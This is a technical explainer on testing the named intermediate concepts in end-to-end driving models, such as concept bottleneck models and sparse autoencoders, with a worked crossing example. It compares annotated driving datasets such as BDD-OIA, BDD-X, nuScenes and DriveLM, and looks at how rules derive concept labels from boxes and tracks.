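# Testing whether the intermediate concepts in driving models are correct, using annotated scene datasets

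## What an intermediate concept is and what a test of it can compare

An intermediate concept in a driving model is a property of the scene or the car that a person can name, such as "red light" or "pedestrian ahead", and that the model represents between its sensor data and its driving decision. Engineers look for these concepts because modern driving models are large neural networks whose internal numbers have no obvious meaning. If a model uses a value for "red light" when deciding whether to brake, a person can check that value against the actual traffic light. This check usually uses an annotated scene dataset, which contains recorded driving scenes where people, rules or other models have given each concept a value, called the concept label. Some datasets have boxes around objects, while others have reasons for an action or sentences about the scene.

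The example throughout is a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The traffic light facing it is red, a pedestrian is walking across, and the car stops. Stopping is correct, but that does not show that the concepts behind the decision are correct.

### From sensor data to a path

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the classical design, in which separate modules work in sequence. Perception detects and classifies objects and estimates their positions and speeds. Prediction forecasts where those objects will go over the next several seconds. Planning generates a path for the car, and control turns the path into steering, throttle and braking commands. The concepts are explicit in this design because one module passes information such as "pedestrian on the crossing" to the next.

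End-to-end models blur these boundaries. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to any system trained as a whole to produce the final driving action or plan. Its inputs may include camera images, laser and radar measurements, the car's own speed, maps and a route command, and its output may be steering and throttle values, a few points to drive through, or a full trajectory. Such systems can still contain structure. DeepDriving, an early one, predicted affordances (quantities of direct use to a driver) before any control command, and many current systems build an internal map of the space around the car.

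Other models have almost no named structure. The planner that Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) built for *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* takes one front camera image, the car's recent motion and the intended route. A pretrained vision network turns the image into a grid of feature vectors. Recent motion and route go into a separate vector, the query, which passes through four processing blocks that each add information from the image features. The model uses the final query to compute a set of candidate plans, each a sequence of speeds and turning rates, and a simple motion model converts these into positions on the road. A last component assigns each candidate a cost, and the car follows the one with the lowest cost. At the crossing, a candidate that ends before the white line should have a lower cost than one that carries on, but no step in the model is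 labelled "red light".

A developer who wants that name in the model has to decide whether to put it on the path to the decision or beside it. An extra output that predicts "red light" from the same image features is beside the path. It may be accurate, and training it may have improved the features, but changing its value by hand does not change the car's trajectory.

### The concept bottleneck model

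The concept bottleneck model puts the names on the path. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave it its standard form, with knee x-rays and bird photographs as their material. The model has two parts:

ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

Here x is the input, such as a camera image, and ĉ is a list of k predicted concept values, one for each unit of the concept layer. The decision ŷ depends on x only through ĉ. Hats mark predictions, and c and y are the corresponding labels.

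Take three concepts for the crossing: "red light", "pedestrian on the crossing" and "stopped car ahead". Suppose g outputs 0.95, 0.90 and 0.05. Suppose also that f multiplies these by 4, 5 and 4, adds the results, subtracts 2, and stops the car if the total is above zero. The total is 3.8 + 4.5 + 0.2 − 2 = 6.5, so the car stops. (The numbers are invented, and f in a real model may be another neural network, in which case the arithmetic is no longer so easy to follow.)

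Training needs scenes that carry both a decision label and concept labels. The loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, has two terms:

loss = Σᵢ [ T(ŷᵢ, yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ C(ĉᵢⱼ, cᵢⱼ) ]

The index i runs over scenes and j over concepts. T measures the error in the decision, C measures the error in one concept, and λ sets the weight of the concept errors. Sawada and Nakamura (2022), in *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts*, applied this loss to BDD-OIA, a driving dataset with four actions and 21 concepts, as the base of a model to which they added unlabelled concepts. For both terms they used binary cross-entropy, which is −ln ĉ when the label is 1 and −ln(1 − ĉ) when it is 0. At the red light, a predicted value of 0.95 adds 0.05 to the concept term and a value of 0.5 adds 0.69. When λ is near zero, the concept labels have almost no effect and the network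 is an ordinary end-to-end model with a middle layer of k units.

Joint training minimises both terms together. Koh and colleagues also describe two alternatives. In sequential training, the developer first fits g to the concept labels, freezes it, and then fits f to g's outputs. In independent training, the developer fits f to the true concept labels, so f receives g's imperfect outputs only when the model is in use. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) notes that independent training keeps the concepts closest to their human meaning but creates this mismatch between training and use. Joint training encourages g to encode in ĉ any information that helps the decision, even if it doesn't belong to the concept. This extra information is usually called leakage, and *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) raised the problem early.

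The concept values also have to capture everything in the image that is useful for the decision, as Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) explain in *What's in the Bottle?*, a survey of more than 100 such models. This condition is very hard to meet in driving. If a police officer waves the car through the red light and no concept covers police officers, either f cannot respond to the officer or the information reaches f through a unit named for something else.

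### Three other ways to obtain concepts

Concept labels are expensive, so one variant uses text in their place during training. It needs a vision-language model, a network trained on images and captions to give a picture and a fitting description similar vectors. *Driving through the Concept Gridlock* (Echterhoff, Yan and colleagues, 2023) collects sentences of the form "a photo of ...", some from a language model and some from human scene descriptions. It uses the cosine similarity between each sentence's vector and the image's vector as the value of that concept. A sentence about a pedestrian at a red light, for example, would give one such value. Cosine similarity lies between −1 and 1 and is not a probability, so deciding whether a concept is present requires choosing a threshold. The paper's f also receives the car's past speed, its steering angle and its distance to the vehicle ahead,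 so part of the input bypasses the concepts and the bottleneck is not strict.

A team that wants to keep a planner that already drives well can instead add a concept layer to it. This layer is a small module that takes the planner's internal activity and outputs values for named concepts. CW-Net, published in *Nature* in 2026 by researchers at the driving company Motional and at MIT, is an example. It matters whether the final path is computed from these values or separately from them.

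The sparse autoencoder learns features that initially have no names. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, applied it to the layer just before a planner scores its candidate trajectories. If a is the list of numbers in that layer, the autoencoder learns a dictionary D and a longer list z such that a ≈ Dz, and a rule sets all but the k largest entries of z to zero. Each entry of z is a feature. To name a feature, a researcher collects the scenes in which it is most active and looks for what they share. If they all show red lights, the researcher might name it "red light". Motzkus and Bernhard warn that a feature is not guaranteed to correspond to a clear concept. A bottleneck model is trained on the labels, whereas an autoencoder is trained without them, and they are used afterwards to check a name that was chosen by looking at a few dozen images.

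### Four questions about one stop

*Does the concept match the scene?* At the crossing the "red light" unit outputs 0.95 and the label is 1, so with a cut-off at 0.5 the two agree. Of the four questions this is the only one that a label settles directly, and even then only as far as the label itself is right. Over many scenes the agreement comes down to four counts. The following are invented, for 1,000 scenes at crossings:

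| | Label: red light | Label: no red light |
|---|---|---|
| Unit above 0.5 | 160 | 20 |
| Unit at or below 0.5 | 40 | 780 |

Precision is the share of detections that are right, here 160 of 180, or 0.89. Recall is the share of true cases that the unit detects, here 160 of 200, or 0.80. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.84. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower figure, so a unit cannot get a high F1 by firing at everything or at almost nothing. Accuracy is less useful for rare concepts. It is 0.94 in this table, but a unit that never fired would reach 0.80.

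*Does the concept carry only its stated meaning?* Suppose that 160 of the 200 red-light scenes also contain a stopped car with its brake lights on, and that 20 of the other 800 scenes do too. A unit that responds to brake lights and ignores traffic lights would produce the table above. Koh and colleagues note in a footnote that a model that has learned a spurious correlation can still show high concept accuracy on a skewed validation set. If the dataset also labels brake lights, a tester can check the 40 red-light scenes without such a car, where this unit's recall is zero.

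A "red light" unit can also detect the light correctly while carrying information about something else. Suppose the light is red, and the unit's value is 0.95 when a pedestrian is on the crossing and 0.80 when the crossing is empty. Both values count as correct detections, but f can still use the difference to recover whether a pedestrian is there. The table of counts cannot show this because the cut-off removes the difference. Two units can also have their meanings exchanged, so that the "red light" unit responds to pedestrians and the "pedestrian" unit responds to red lights. When a red light and a pedestrian appear together, both units match their labels and the car stops. This exchange is one form of reasoning shortcut, the researchers' term for a wrong assignment of meanings that still yields the right decisions. The exchange shows only in scenes where a red light or a pedestrian appears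 alone.

*Does the decision depend on the concept?* An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reports what produced the model's decision. If a car stops at a red light, "the car stopped because the light was red" may still be an unfaithful explanation, because the model may have stopped for another reason. Motzkus and Bernhard point out that a feature can be highly active without being used to choose the trajectory. They also found that features they had named for a car ahead influenced the planner's traffic-light score, probably because stopped cars and red lights often appear together in the recordings. Scene labels cannot show whether a decision depended on a concept, because they describe the street rather than what happens inside the model.

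A tester can settle this with an intervention, setting the value by hand and observing the decision. In the worked example, changing "red light" from 0.95 to 0 lowers the total from 6.5 to 2.7, and the car still stops. Changing only "pedestrian on the crossing" to 0 lowers the total to 2.0, and the car still stops. With both at 0, the total is −1.8 and the car drives on. A tester who edited one concept at a time and recorded only "stop" or "go" would wrongly conclude that neither concept mattered. It is safer to record the total too.

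Koh and colleagues stress that such an edit changes only the model's value for the concept and not the real scene, so it tests f but not g. Gagvani and colleagues also edit the image, altering a traffic light while keeping recent motion and route fixed, which tests the chain from its beginning. The motion has to stay fixed because earlier work, which they cite, found that a model given only a car's past motion can score well in open-loop tests, where the model's choices do not change what happens next in the recording. If a car has been slowing for two seconds, a model can predict that it will probably stop without using a concept for the light.

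*Does the result hold elsewhere?* The answers to the first three questions describe the scenes they came from. In another city, the lights may hang on the far side of the junction, and pedestrians may cross where there are no markings. A tester can use labels from the new city to compare the concept with the scene again, but also has to repeat the tests of meaning and dependence. For example, the brake-light unit would look worse in a town with little traffic and better in a jam. The same difficulty can arise on familiar roads once the model is in control. Guan and colleagues describe how a learned driver that departs from the expert's behaviour can enter states that are rare in its training data, where its errors compound. If a car brakes two metres late at the crossing, the traffic light is higher in its camera image or out of view, and a dataset of well-driven approaches has few such frames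 to label.

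## Choosing a dataset: what the human labels record

Before choosing a dataset, a tester has to find out what the annotators saw and what question they were answering, because the same label can mean different things in different datasets. Suppose an image of a crossing has the value 0 for the concept "pedestrian". In one dataset, this means that nobody is in view. In another, it means the annotator judged that no pedestrian had made the car stop, even if people fill the pavement. A model that detects pedestrians perfectly would score well on the first dataset and badly on the second.

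### BDD-OIA: reasons for actions a car could take

BDD-OIA, the dataset on which Sawada and Nakamura trained their bottleneck models, is a common choice for testing named driving concepts. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles*, built it from BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 dashcam videos. To get scenes in which the driver has something to decide, they kept clips with at least 5 pedestrians or cyclists and more than 5 vehicles, in varied weather and at different times of day. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then labelled 22,924 five-second clips, using 4 actions and 21 reasons. Xu and colleagues do not publish the instructions given to workers or say how often two workers agreed.

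The project's web page, which has the same title, *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), gives a looser selection rule of more than 5 pedestrians *or* more than 5 vehicles. *Noise-Free Explanation for Driving Action Prediction* (2024) repeats the looser rule. An average BDD100K image already contains 9.7 vehicles, so this rule would admit many scenes with no pedestrians. But Xu and colleagues count 8.0 pedestrians per image in BDD-OIA, against 1.2 in BDD100K, which fits the stricter rule much better. If the stricter rule is correct, almost every scene contains pedestrians, and BDD-OIA can't be used to measure how often a "pedestrian" unit fires when there are none.

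The action labels record what the annotator thought the car could do next, so one image can have several. They don't record what the driver did. Xu and colleagues computed the driver's actions from BDD100K's motion sensor data for 11,236 training images and found only 111 labels for left and 94 for right. Annotators judged each of those two actions possible in more than 5,900 clips.

It is less clear whether "move forward" and "stop/slow down" can both be right for one image. *Noise-Free Explanation for Driving Action Prediction* reads such a pair as meaning that the car may do either. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025), a paper on reasoning shortcuts, calls it a labelling error, because the two actions exclude each other. The counts favour the second reading. "Move forward" applies to 12,491 clips and "stop/slow down" to 10,432, which makes 22,923, one fewer than the number of clips. Annotators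 seem to have picked exactly one of the two nearly every time. (Clips with both and clips with neither could also cancel out, but then the near-exact match would be a coincidence.)

Each reason belongs to an action. Three are reasons to move forward: a green light, a clear road, and traffic to follow. Six are reasons to stop: a traffic light, a traffic sign, and an obstacle that is a car, a person, a rider or something else. Left and right have six each, of which three permit the manoeuvre and three rule it out. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) turns the six reasons for the left into a rule that a model can use:

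(left-turn lane ∨ green light for left ∨ car ahead turning left) ∧ ¬(no lane on the left ∨ obstacle there ∨ solid line) ⇒ turn left

The rule makes sense for turns, but it doesn't explain most of the left labels. About 5,900 clips have the left action, but the three permitting reasons have only 1,404 labels in total, so at most 1,404 clips can satisfy the first bracket. Xu and colleagues found few opportunities to turn in BDD100K, so they merged lane changes with turns. This is a likely cause of the gap, because a car can change lanes without a turn lane or a green arrow.

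Some reasons explain why the car could not make a particular manoeuvre, so they appear beside other actions. *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model for Explainable Autonomous Driving* (Hosseini Azad, Baradaran Shokouhi and colleagues, 2026) lists 33 compatible pairs of actions and reasons, in which "solid line on the left" can accompany moving forward or stopping. A 0 for such a reason is weak evidence that the object it names is absent. For example, if a parked van blocks the left lane, an annotator can name the van and leave out the solid line next to it.

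The same holds for people. *Right for the Right Reasons* shows two BDD-OIA images with pedestrians in view. Only one has the pedestrian label, because the pedestrians in the other had not caused the car to stop. "Obstacle: person" is therefore a relevance label, which marks an object as mattering to the driving decision.

BDD-AD may be the better choice for a tester who wants labels that record what is present in the scene instead. It relabels 10,000 BDD-OIA images with four actions and six descriptions of the surroundings, such as "traffic light allows" and "left side has solid line". Annotators marked each description as true or false, but none of the six is about pedestrians.

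### Which count belongs to which reason

Anyone who reports results for single concepts in BDD-OIA has a more basic problem, which is that published tables disagree about which reason is which. Xu and colleagues and Hosseini Azad and colleagues print the same 21 counts in the same sequence, but beside different names. Some of the differences are very large:

| Reason | Count in Xu and colleagues | Count in Hosseini Azad and colleagues |
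|---|---|---|
| Obstacle: car | 233 | 5,381 |
| Obstacle: person | 163 | 1,539 |
| Obstacle: rider | 5,255 | 233 |
| Traffic light (reason to stop) | 5,381 | 5,255 |
| No lane on the left | 150 | 4,514 |
| On the left-turn lane | 154 | 666 |
| On the right-turn lane | 6,081 | 885 |

The second column of counts looks more plausible. On streets chosen for their traffic, other cars should make the car stop more often than cyclists do. It is also hard to explain why 6,081 clips would show a car in a right-turn lane and only 154 a car in a left-turn lane, since Xu and colleagues found few turns. This evidence is not conclusive, and later work has followed the 2020 names. For example, *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024), which includes BDD-OIA among its test sets, lists 5,255 riders and 233 cars.

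If the 2020 names are wrong and a tester applies them to the label files, the average score over all 21 reasons stays the same, because it doesn't depend on the names. But the score for "rider" would actually be the score for traffic lights, and a rule such as the one for turning left would combine the wrong columns. A tester can check this quickly by opening fifty images with the "rider" label and seeing whether they mostly show cyclists in the car's way or red lights.

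This doubt also affects an example in *Right for the Right Reasons*. The paper shows two images labelled "rider" as the cause of a stop, and in one of them the rider is already far away. It explains that only the earlier frames reveal the cause, while the model receives a single frame. That may well be correct, since annotators labelled whole clips but Xu and colleagues trained and tested on the last frame of each, so some labels must refer to things no longer visible. But if the column holds traffic-light labels, this label is unrelated to the distant rider.

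Under either set of names, few clips have a person as the reason for stopping, at most 1,539 of 22,924. A unit that correctly detected every pedestrian in view would fire on nearly all images, so its precision against this label would be about 0.07. This low precision would not mean that the unit fails to detect pedestrians.

The rarest reason has 150 clips, but one table lists it as "no lane on the left" and the other as "front car turning left". About a fifth of the clips are in the test set, so it should contain around 30 of these. If a unit detects 15 of the 30, its recall is 0.5, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.33 to 0.67. A tester could only tell which of two models was better on this reason if their results differed greatly.

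### Why the totals differ, and a smaller copy on other roads

Papers on BDD-OIA report two totals:

| | Training | Validation | Test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 16,082 | 2,270 | 4,572 | 22,924 |
| Hosseini Azad and colleagues | 16,028 | 2,259 | 4,548 | 22,835 |

*Development and testing of an image transformer for explainable autonomous driving systems* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses the first split, and several other papers give only rounded figures such as 16,000, 2,000 and 4,500. Hosseini Azad and colleagues do not say why they have 89 fewer images. The three parts are missing 54, 11 and 24 images, about half a per cent or less of each. This looks more like unusable or missing files than a new division of the data, so the released set may be slightly smaller than the one in the 2020 paper.

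Losing 24 test images hardly affects the score for a common reason, but if a reason has only 30 test cases, losing three or four of them could change its score noticeably. It is therefore good practice to report how many images were loaded.

Some labels are also wrong. Hosseini Azad and colleagues show an image in which annotators labelled a right turn as allowed, although snow, a pavement and a person leave no lane there. They say their model was right and the human label wrong, which is probably true. But they chose the example after seeing their model's answer, and two such images are too few to show how common these errors are.

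The developers of the driving model NLE-DM created nu-AR by labeling 1,502 images from nuScenes, a dataset recorded in Boston and Singapore, with the same 4 actions and 21 reasons as BDD-OIA. A tester can therefore repeat a BDD-OIA test on other roads without changing the list of concepts. nu-AR is useful for frequent reasons such as "road is clear", which has 744 images. "Obstacle: rider" has 10, "traffic sign" has 2, and two of the turn reasons have none, so a tester can't use nu-AR to confirm or refute anything about these. Traffic in Singapore drives on the left. If nu-AR includes images from there, a right turn in them crosses oncoming traffic, and the concepts for left and right describe different situations than in America.

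### Reasons in free text

BDD-X, also based on dashcam videos from the Berkeley DeepDrive project, let annotators write their own answers instead of choosing from a fixed list of 21. For *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) recruited Mechanical Turk workers who knew US driving rules and had passed a qualification test. Each worker imagined being a driving instructor while watching a video of about 40 seconds, which they could pause and rewind. The worker marked when each action began and ended, then wrote what the driver was doing in one box and why in another. For the crossing, the boxes might contain "The car is stopping" and "because the light is red". The dataset has 6,984 videos, totaling 77 hours of driving, and more than 26,000 pairs of actions and reasons.

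The sentences include details that no list of 21 would cover, such as a car pulling over to avoid a large pothole. But the sentences are harder to use as concept labels, because someone first has to decide which wordings count as "red light". Omissions are also ambiguous, as in BDD-OIA. A worker who explains a stop by the light has no need to mention a pedestrian, so a sentence that doesn't mention one doesn't show that the crossing was empty.

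Unlike Xu and colleagues, Kim and colleagues measured agreement, using 998 videos that two workers each labelled. They compared the wording with CIDEr, which scores the overlap between sentences and gives rare words more weight. Where the two workers marked overlapping stretches of video, their reasons scored 97, compared with 28 for randomly paired reasons. Part of this clear agreement comes from the action alone. For 165 clips in which both workers described the action in identical words, their reasons scored 201, while reasons paired from *different* videos with the same action scored 137. Many stops are for red lights, so two people can write similar reasons without noticing the same things in the scene.

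The workers were also observers, and nobody asked the drivers for their reasons. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations are therefore rationalisations after the fact. A BDD-X sentence records what a competent viewer would tell a learner about the manoeuvre, which may differ from the driver's actual reason, and even more from what causes a model's output.

Newer datasets are larger, but people may have checked the reasons in them rather than written them. Motional says its nuReasoning dataset has 247,000 reasoning annotations, with human-verified quality checks, for over 105 hours of unusual situations such as animals crossing and road works at night. Someone checking a proposed reason sees it before forming their own view, so they may accept a plausible reason that they would not have written.

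### Boxes, tracks and maps

For the question "is a pedestrian on the crossing?", a dataset that gives no reasons for the car's actions can be the best one. nuScenes contains 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds, with camera, laser and radar data and about 1.4 million three-dimensional boxes. Its annotators marked objects of 23 classes whether or not they affected the car. Boxes for the same object share an identifier over time, forming a track, and a map shows the lanes and pedestrian crossings.

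A tester can combine nuScenes's pedestrian boxes with its map of crossings. If a pedestrian's box lies inside a mapped crossing, the pedestrian is on it. If no box does, a label of 0 correctly records that no pedestrian is on a crossing, unless the annotators missed someone. nuScenes is much less helpful for "red light", because its map shows where traffic lights stand but the dataset doesn't label their colour.

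nuPlan, a sister dataset made for testing planners, does contain traffic-light states, and with well over a thousand hours of driving it is far larger. An automatic system produced its tracks and light states, however, so in nuPlan a tester compares one machine's output with another's.

Neither dataset records why the human driver acted. If a car stops at a crossing with a pedestrian ahead, a stopped van to the left and a cyclist behind, all three are labeled with the same kind of box, and nothing marks which of them the driver stopped for.

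### Relevance labels, and whether DriveLM is their only source

DriveLM partly fills this gap for nuScenes. Its annotators selected important frames and the key objects in them, and the dataset links questions and answers about what each object is, what it will do and how the car should respond. The selections of key objects serve as relevance labels. An unselected object may be harmless, or the annotator may have thought it slightly less important than the selected ones.

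Relevance labels also exist outside DriveLM, so a 2025 paper's claim that DriveLM is their only source is false as a general statement. The clearest counterexample is the Honda Research Institute Driving Dataset (HDD), which is five years older than DriveLM. Ramanishka (2018) describes the dataset, which has about 100 hours of driving in the San Francisco Bay Area and four layers of labels. The first names the manoeuvre the driver intends, such as a left turn. The second names an action that something in the scene forced on the driver, such as a stop. The third names the cause of that action, such as congestion, and a box in the image marks the vehicle responsible. The fourth, called attention, covers road users the driver should be aware of. The third layer is about as direct a relevance label as an outside observer can give, but it exists only where the driver reacted to something.

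DRAMA, also from Honda's researchers, is a second counterexample. In more than 17,000 short clips from Tokyo, annotators boxed the object that posed a risk to the car and explained why in words. BDD-OIA is a weaker third counterexample because its labels mark relevance for the whole image, with no box to show which pedestrian mattered.

PSI fits less well because its labels record judgements about a pedestrian's intention. Twenty-four drivers of varied backgrounds watched videos from a moving car, judged whether a pedestrian intended to cross in front of it, and explained their judgements. The explanations often mention what a driver found relevant. PSI's advantage is that several people judged the same pedestrian, so a tester can see where they disagreed and avoid penalising a model for missing an intention that half the drivers also missed.

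DriveLM marks key objects in nuScenes frames, which already have three-dimensional boxes and maps. A tester can therefore compare the nuScenes label that a pedestrian is present with the DriveLM label that the same pedestrian is relevant in the same frame. HDD, DRAMA and PSI have no link to nuScenes, so they don't allow this comparison with its labels.

### Who does what, and where

ROAD labels events in videos recorded in Oxford. Annotators drew boxes around each road user over time and labelled the type of agent, its action and its location, for instance a pedestrian, crossing from the left, at the crossing. They also boxed traffic lights and labelled their colour. These labels are unusually complete for the running example, because annotators recorded both "red light" and "pedestrian on the crossing" from what they saw, without having to judge what caused the stop.

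An extension, ROAD-Waymo, applies compatible labels to 198,000 frames from several American cities, with 3.9 million boxes. It also uses an automatic check for label combinations that break stated requirements. With the original dataset and the extension, a tester can measure a concept in both Britain and the United States using the same definitions, but nu-AR is too small to allow this for rare concepts.

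ROAD describes each road user separately, so it has no label for a relation such as "yielding to". *Ordered Atomic Activity for Fine-grained Interactive Traffic Scenario Understanding* (Agarwal and Chen, 2023) introduces OATS, a dataset that comes closer to labelling such relations. It divides a junction into numbered zones and corners and records who moves from which to which, and in what order. A group of pedestrians crossing in front of the car is labelled "C1 → C4: P+", where C1 and C4 are corners and P+ means several pedestrians. If the car moves after they do, it may have yielded, or it may have been waiting at a red light, so the order helps to identify yielding but doesn't settle every case.

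### Matching a dataset to a concept question

| Dataset | What its label records | A question it can answer | A question it can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDD-OIA | Actions a viewer thought possible, and reasons from a list of 21 | Does the unit for a frequent reason agree with viewers of busy streets? | Is any pedestrian in view? |
| nu-AR | The same actions and reasons, for 1,502 nuScenes images | Does agreement on "road is clear" hold on other roads? | Does agreement on "rider" hold there? |
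| BDD-X | What the driver did and why, in an observer's words | Does the concept match the reason a viewer would give? | Was an unmentioned object absent? |
| nuScenes | Objects in three dimensions, with tracks and a map | Is a pedestrian on the crossing? | Is the light red? |
| nuPlan | Automatic tracks and traffic-light states, with a map | Does the concept agree with the automatic labels over many hours? | Would a person looking at the scene agree? |
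| DriveLM | Key objects, with linked questions and answers | Does the concept respond to the objects an annotator selected? | Did an unselected object have no effect on the driver? |
| DRAMA | A risky object and a description of the risk | Does a "hazard" unit fire for the object that people chose? | How often does it fire on uneventful roads? |
| HDD | Manoeuvre, forced action, boxed cause, and attention | Which road user did an observer blame for the stop? | What did the driver actually have in mind? |
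| PSI | Several drivers' judgements of a pedestrian's intention | Is the model unsure where people disagree? | Is the traffic light red? |
| ROAD | Agent, action and place for each road user | Is someone crossing, and from which side? | Did that person cause the car to stop? |
| OATS | The order in which road users cross numbered zones | Who went first? | Did the other one wait out of courtesy or because of a red light? |

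## Deriving concept labels from boxes and tracks, and checking them

Datasets with good boxes rarely have labels for "close to a vehicle", "following" or "yielding to a pedestrian", so a tester has to compute them. A rule takes each box's position and size, its movement between frames and sometimes a map, and returns 1 or 0. These labels take little work to produce, and anyone can read the rule behind them. But a small change to one of the rule's thresholds can turn a correct detection into an error, even though the model and the street are the same.

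### Three labels from one scene

This example uses invented numbers and describes the car at the crossing two seconds before it stops. Positions are in metres from the centre of the car, with x pointing forward and y to the left. The car's lane spans y = −1.75 to y = 1.75, and the map shows the pedestrian crossing between x = 12 and x = 16.

| | Length × width | Centre now (x, y) | Centre 0.5 s ago | Speed |
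|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car itself | 4.5 × 1.8 | (0, 0) | (−3.0, 0) | 6.0 m/s |
| Parked van | 5.0 × 2.0 | (7.2, −3.4) | (7.2, −3.4) | 0 |
| Car ahead | 4.5 × 1.8 | (22.0, 0.2) | (18.0, 0.2) | 8.0 m/s |
| Pedestrian | 0.6 × 0.6 | (14.0, −3.0) | (14.0, −3.75) | 1.5 m/s |

The earlier positions are also relative to the car's present position. Without this correction, the parked van would seem to move backwards at 6 m/s. The pedestrian has moved 0.75 m in half a second, or 1.5 m/s. Annotated frames in nuScenes are also half a second apart, so 10 cm errors in opposite directions in two consecutive boxes change the calculated speed by 0.4 m/s.

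The label for "close to a vehicle" depends on the nearest vehicle, which is the van. Its rear edge is at x = 4.7 m and the car's front edge is at x = 2.25 m, so the lengthwise gap is 2.45 m. The sideways gap is 1.50 m. The shortest distance between the two boxes is therefore √(2.45² + 1.50²) = 2.87 m. The label is 1 with a threshold of 3 m, as in CW-Net, but 0 with a threshold of 2.8 m. If the annotator had drawn the van 15 cm further forward, the distance would be just over 3 m and the label would be 0 with both thresholds. The centres of the two vehicles are 7.96 m apart, so a rule that measures between centres needs a much larger threshold.

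The label "following" depends on the lane and the time gap. Suppose the rule requires a moving vehicle ahead in the same lane, less than 3 seconds away. The bumpers are 17.5 m apart, which the car covers in 2.9 seconds at its present speed, so the label is 1. With a limit of 2 seconds, the label would be 0. One second later, the car has slowed to 3 m/s and the gap has grown to 21 m, or 7 seconds, so the label is 0 under either limit.

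The label "yielding to a pedestrian" also requires a prediction. At a steady walking pace, the pedestrian would be in the car's path from 1.2 to 2.8 seconds from now. At a steady 6 m/s, the car's front bumper would reach the pedestrian after 1.9 seconds, so the two paths conflict. In the recording, the car brakes at 3 m/s² and stops after 6 m, 3.75 m short of the crossing, and the pedestrian passes first. The label is therefore 1 under a rule that requires a predicted conflict, braking, and the pedestrian passing first.

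### One word, three distances

Published thresholds differ by far more than 20 cm. *roadscene2vec* (2021) introduces an open-source tool that turns driving video into lists of relations. It defines two objects as "near" if they are within 16 feet (4.9 m) of each other and "visible" within 25 feet (7.6 m). *Work Zones challenge VLM Trajectory Planning* (2025) uses the same names and numbers, but in metres, so "near" means 10 to 16 m and "visible" 16 to 25 m. *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets* (2026) uses the roadscene2vec tool and gives its "near" as 18 to 30 m. The car 22 m ahead in the worked scene would have no distance relation under the first definition, but would be "visible" under the second and "near" under the third. Scores for a "near" unit would therefore not be comparable across these papers.

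The 2021 and 2025 papers both assign a vehicle to the left, middle or right lane by its sideways distance from the car. This works on a straight road, but on a bend with a radius of 60 m, a vehicle 20 m ahead in the same lane is about 3.4 m to the side, and the rule places it in the next lane. *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets* adds that the tool always assumes three lanes, with the car in the middle one, and the same heading for every object. On a two-lane street, an oncoming car therefore gets the same lane label as one overtaking on the left.

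Using a map avoids most of these problems. *Towards Traffic Scene Description* (2021) places each vehicle on a graph of road segments. Two vehicles have a "longitudinal" relation if a path between them uses only segments that continue one another, and a "lateral" relation if the path has exactly one step to an adjacent lane. If the map is correct, the longitudinal relation also holds on bends, so it is a better first condition for "following".

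### Relations as a graph

A tester who needs many relations can compute them all at once and store them in a scene graph, which has a node for each object and a labelled edge for each relation. *NuScenes-SpatialQA* (2025) computes a distance, a lengthwise offset, a sideways offset and a bearing from nuScenes boxes and stores these numbers on each edge. The tester can then set thresholds later, when asking a question. *Road Scene Graph* (2020) instead provides ready-made relationships for 500 nuScenes scenes.

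Other graphs replace the numbers with words. Belmecheri, Gotlieb and colleagues (2024), in *Trustworthy Automated Driving through Qualitative Scene Understanding and Explanations*, built such graphs for 850 nuScenes scenes. They connect any two objects that appear in the same frame and describe the pair, frame by frame, with four qualitative calculi, which are fixed vocabularies for space and motion:

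- Qualitative distance gives a class such as "close" or "far".
- Rectangle algebra compares the extents of two boxes on each axis. Two intervals can lie in 13 ways (one before the other, overlapping, one inside the other and so on), which gives the 169 combinations that *Acquiring Qualitative Explainable Graphs for Automated Driving Scene Interpretation* (2023) checks for each pair.
- The trajectory calculus describes how two objects move in relation to each other, for example a car approaching a pedestrian who is standing still.
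- The star calculus divides the surroundings into four quarters.

In the worked scene, the car ahead comes after the ego car lengthwise. Sideways, the ego car extends from −0.9 to 0.9 m and the car ahead from −0.7 to 1.1 m, so they overlap. If the car ahead were 20 cm further to the right, the sideways relation would be "equal". Measured boxes almost never have exactly equal edges, so a tester who wants to use that relation has to add a tolerance, which is another threshold.

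The choice of measuring point also affects the distance classes. Belmecheri, Gotlieb and colleagues (2025) later described these classes, in *Explainable Scene Understanding with Qualitative Representations and Graph Neural Networks*, as thresholds on the distance between box centres. That rule would treat the parked van as 8 metres away, and the discrepancy is larger for buses and lorries.

Defaults can create labels too. In *From Scene Graphs to Answers* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the program records a nuScenes vehicle as stopped if it has no motion attribute. If that vehicle was moving, a unit that correctly outputs 0 for "stopped vehicle" is marked wrong. The graphs also have six directional relations that depend only on angle, so they can link objects at any distance. Rules on these graphs answered 61.43% of 5,916 questions about the scenes, even with the annotators' own boxes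 as input. This figure doesn't measure the accuracy of the relations, because Wang and colleagues attribute the shortfall largely to wordings and ambiguous references that the rules did not cover.

### What positions leave open

The yielding rule returned 1 for the worked scene, but the light facing the car is red, so the car would have braked in the same way with nobody on the crossing. Positions and speeds fit both yielding and stopping for the light, and nuScenes has no label for the light's colour that could distinguish them.

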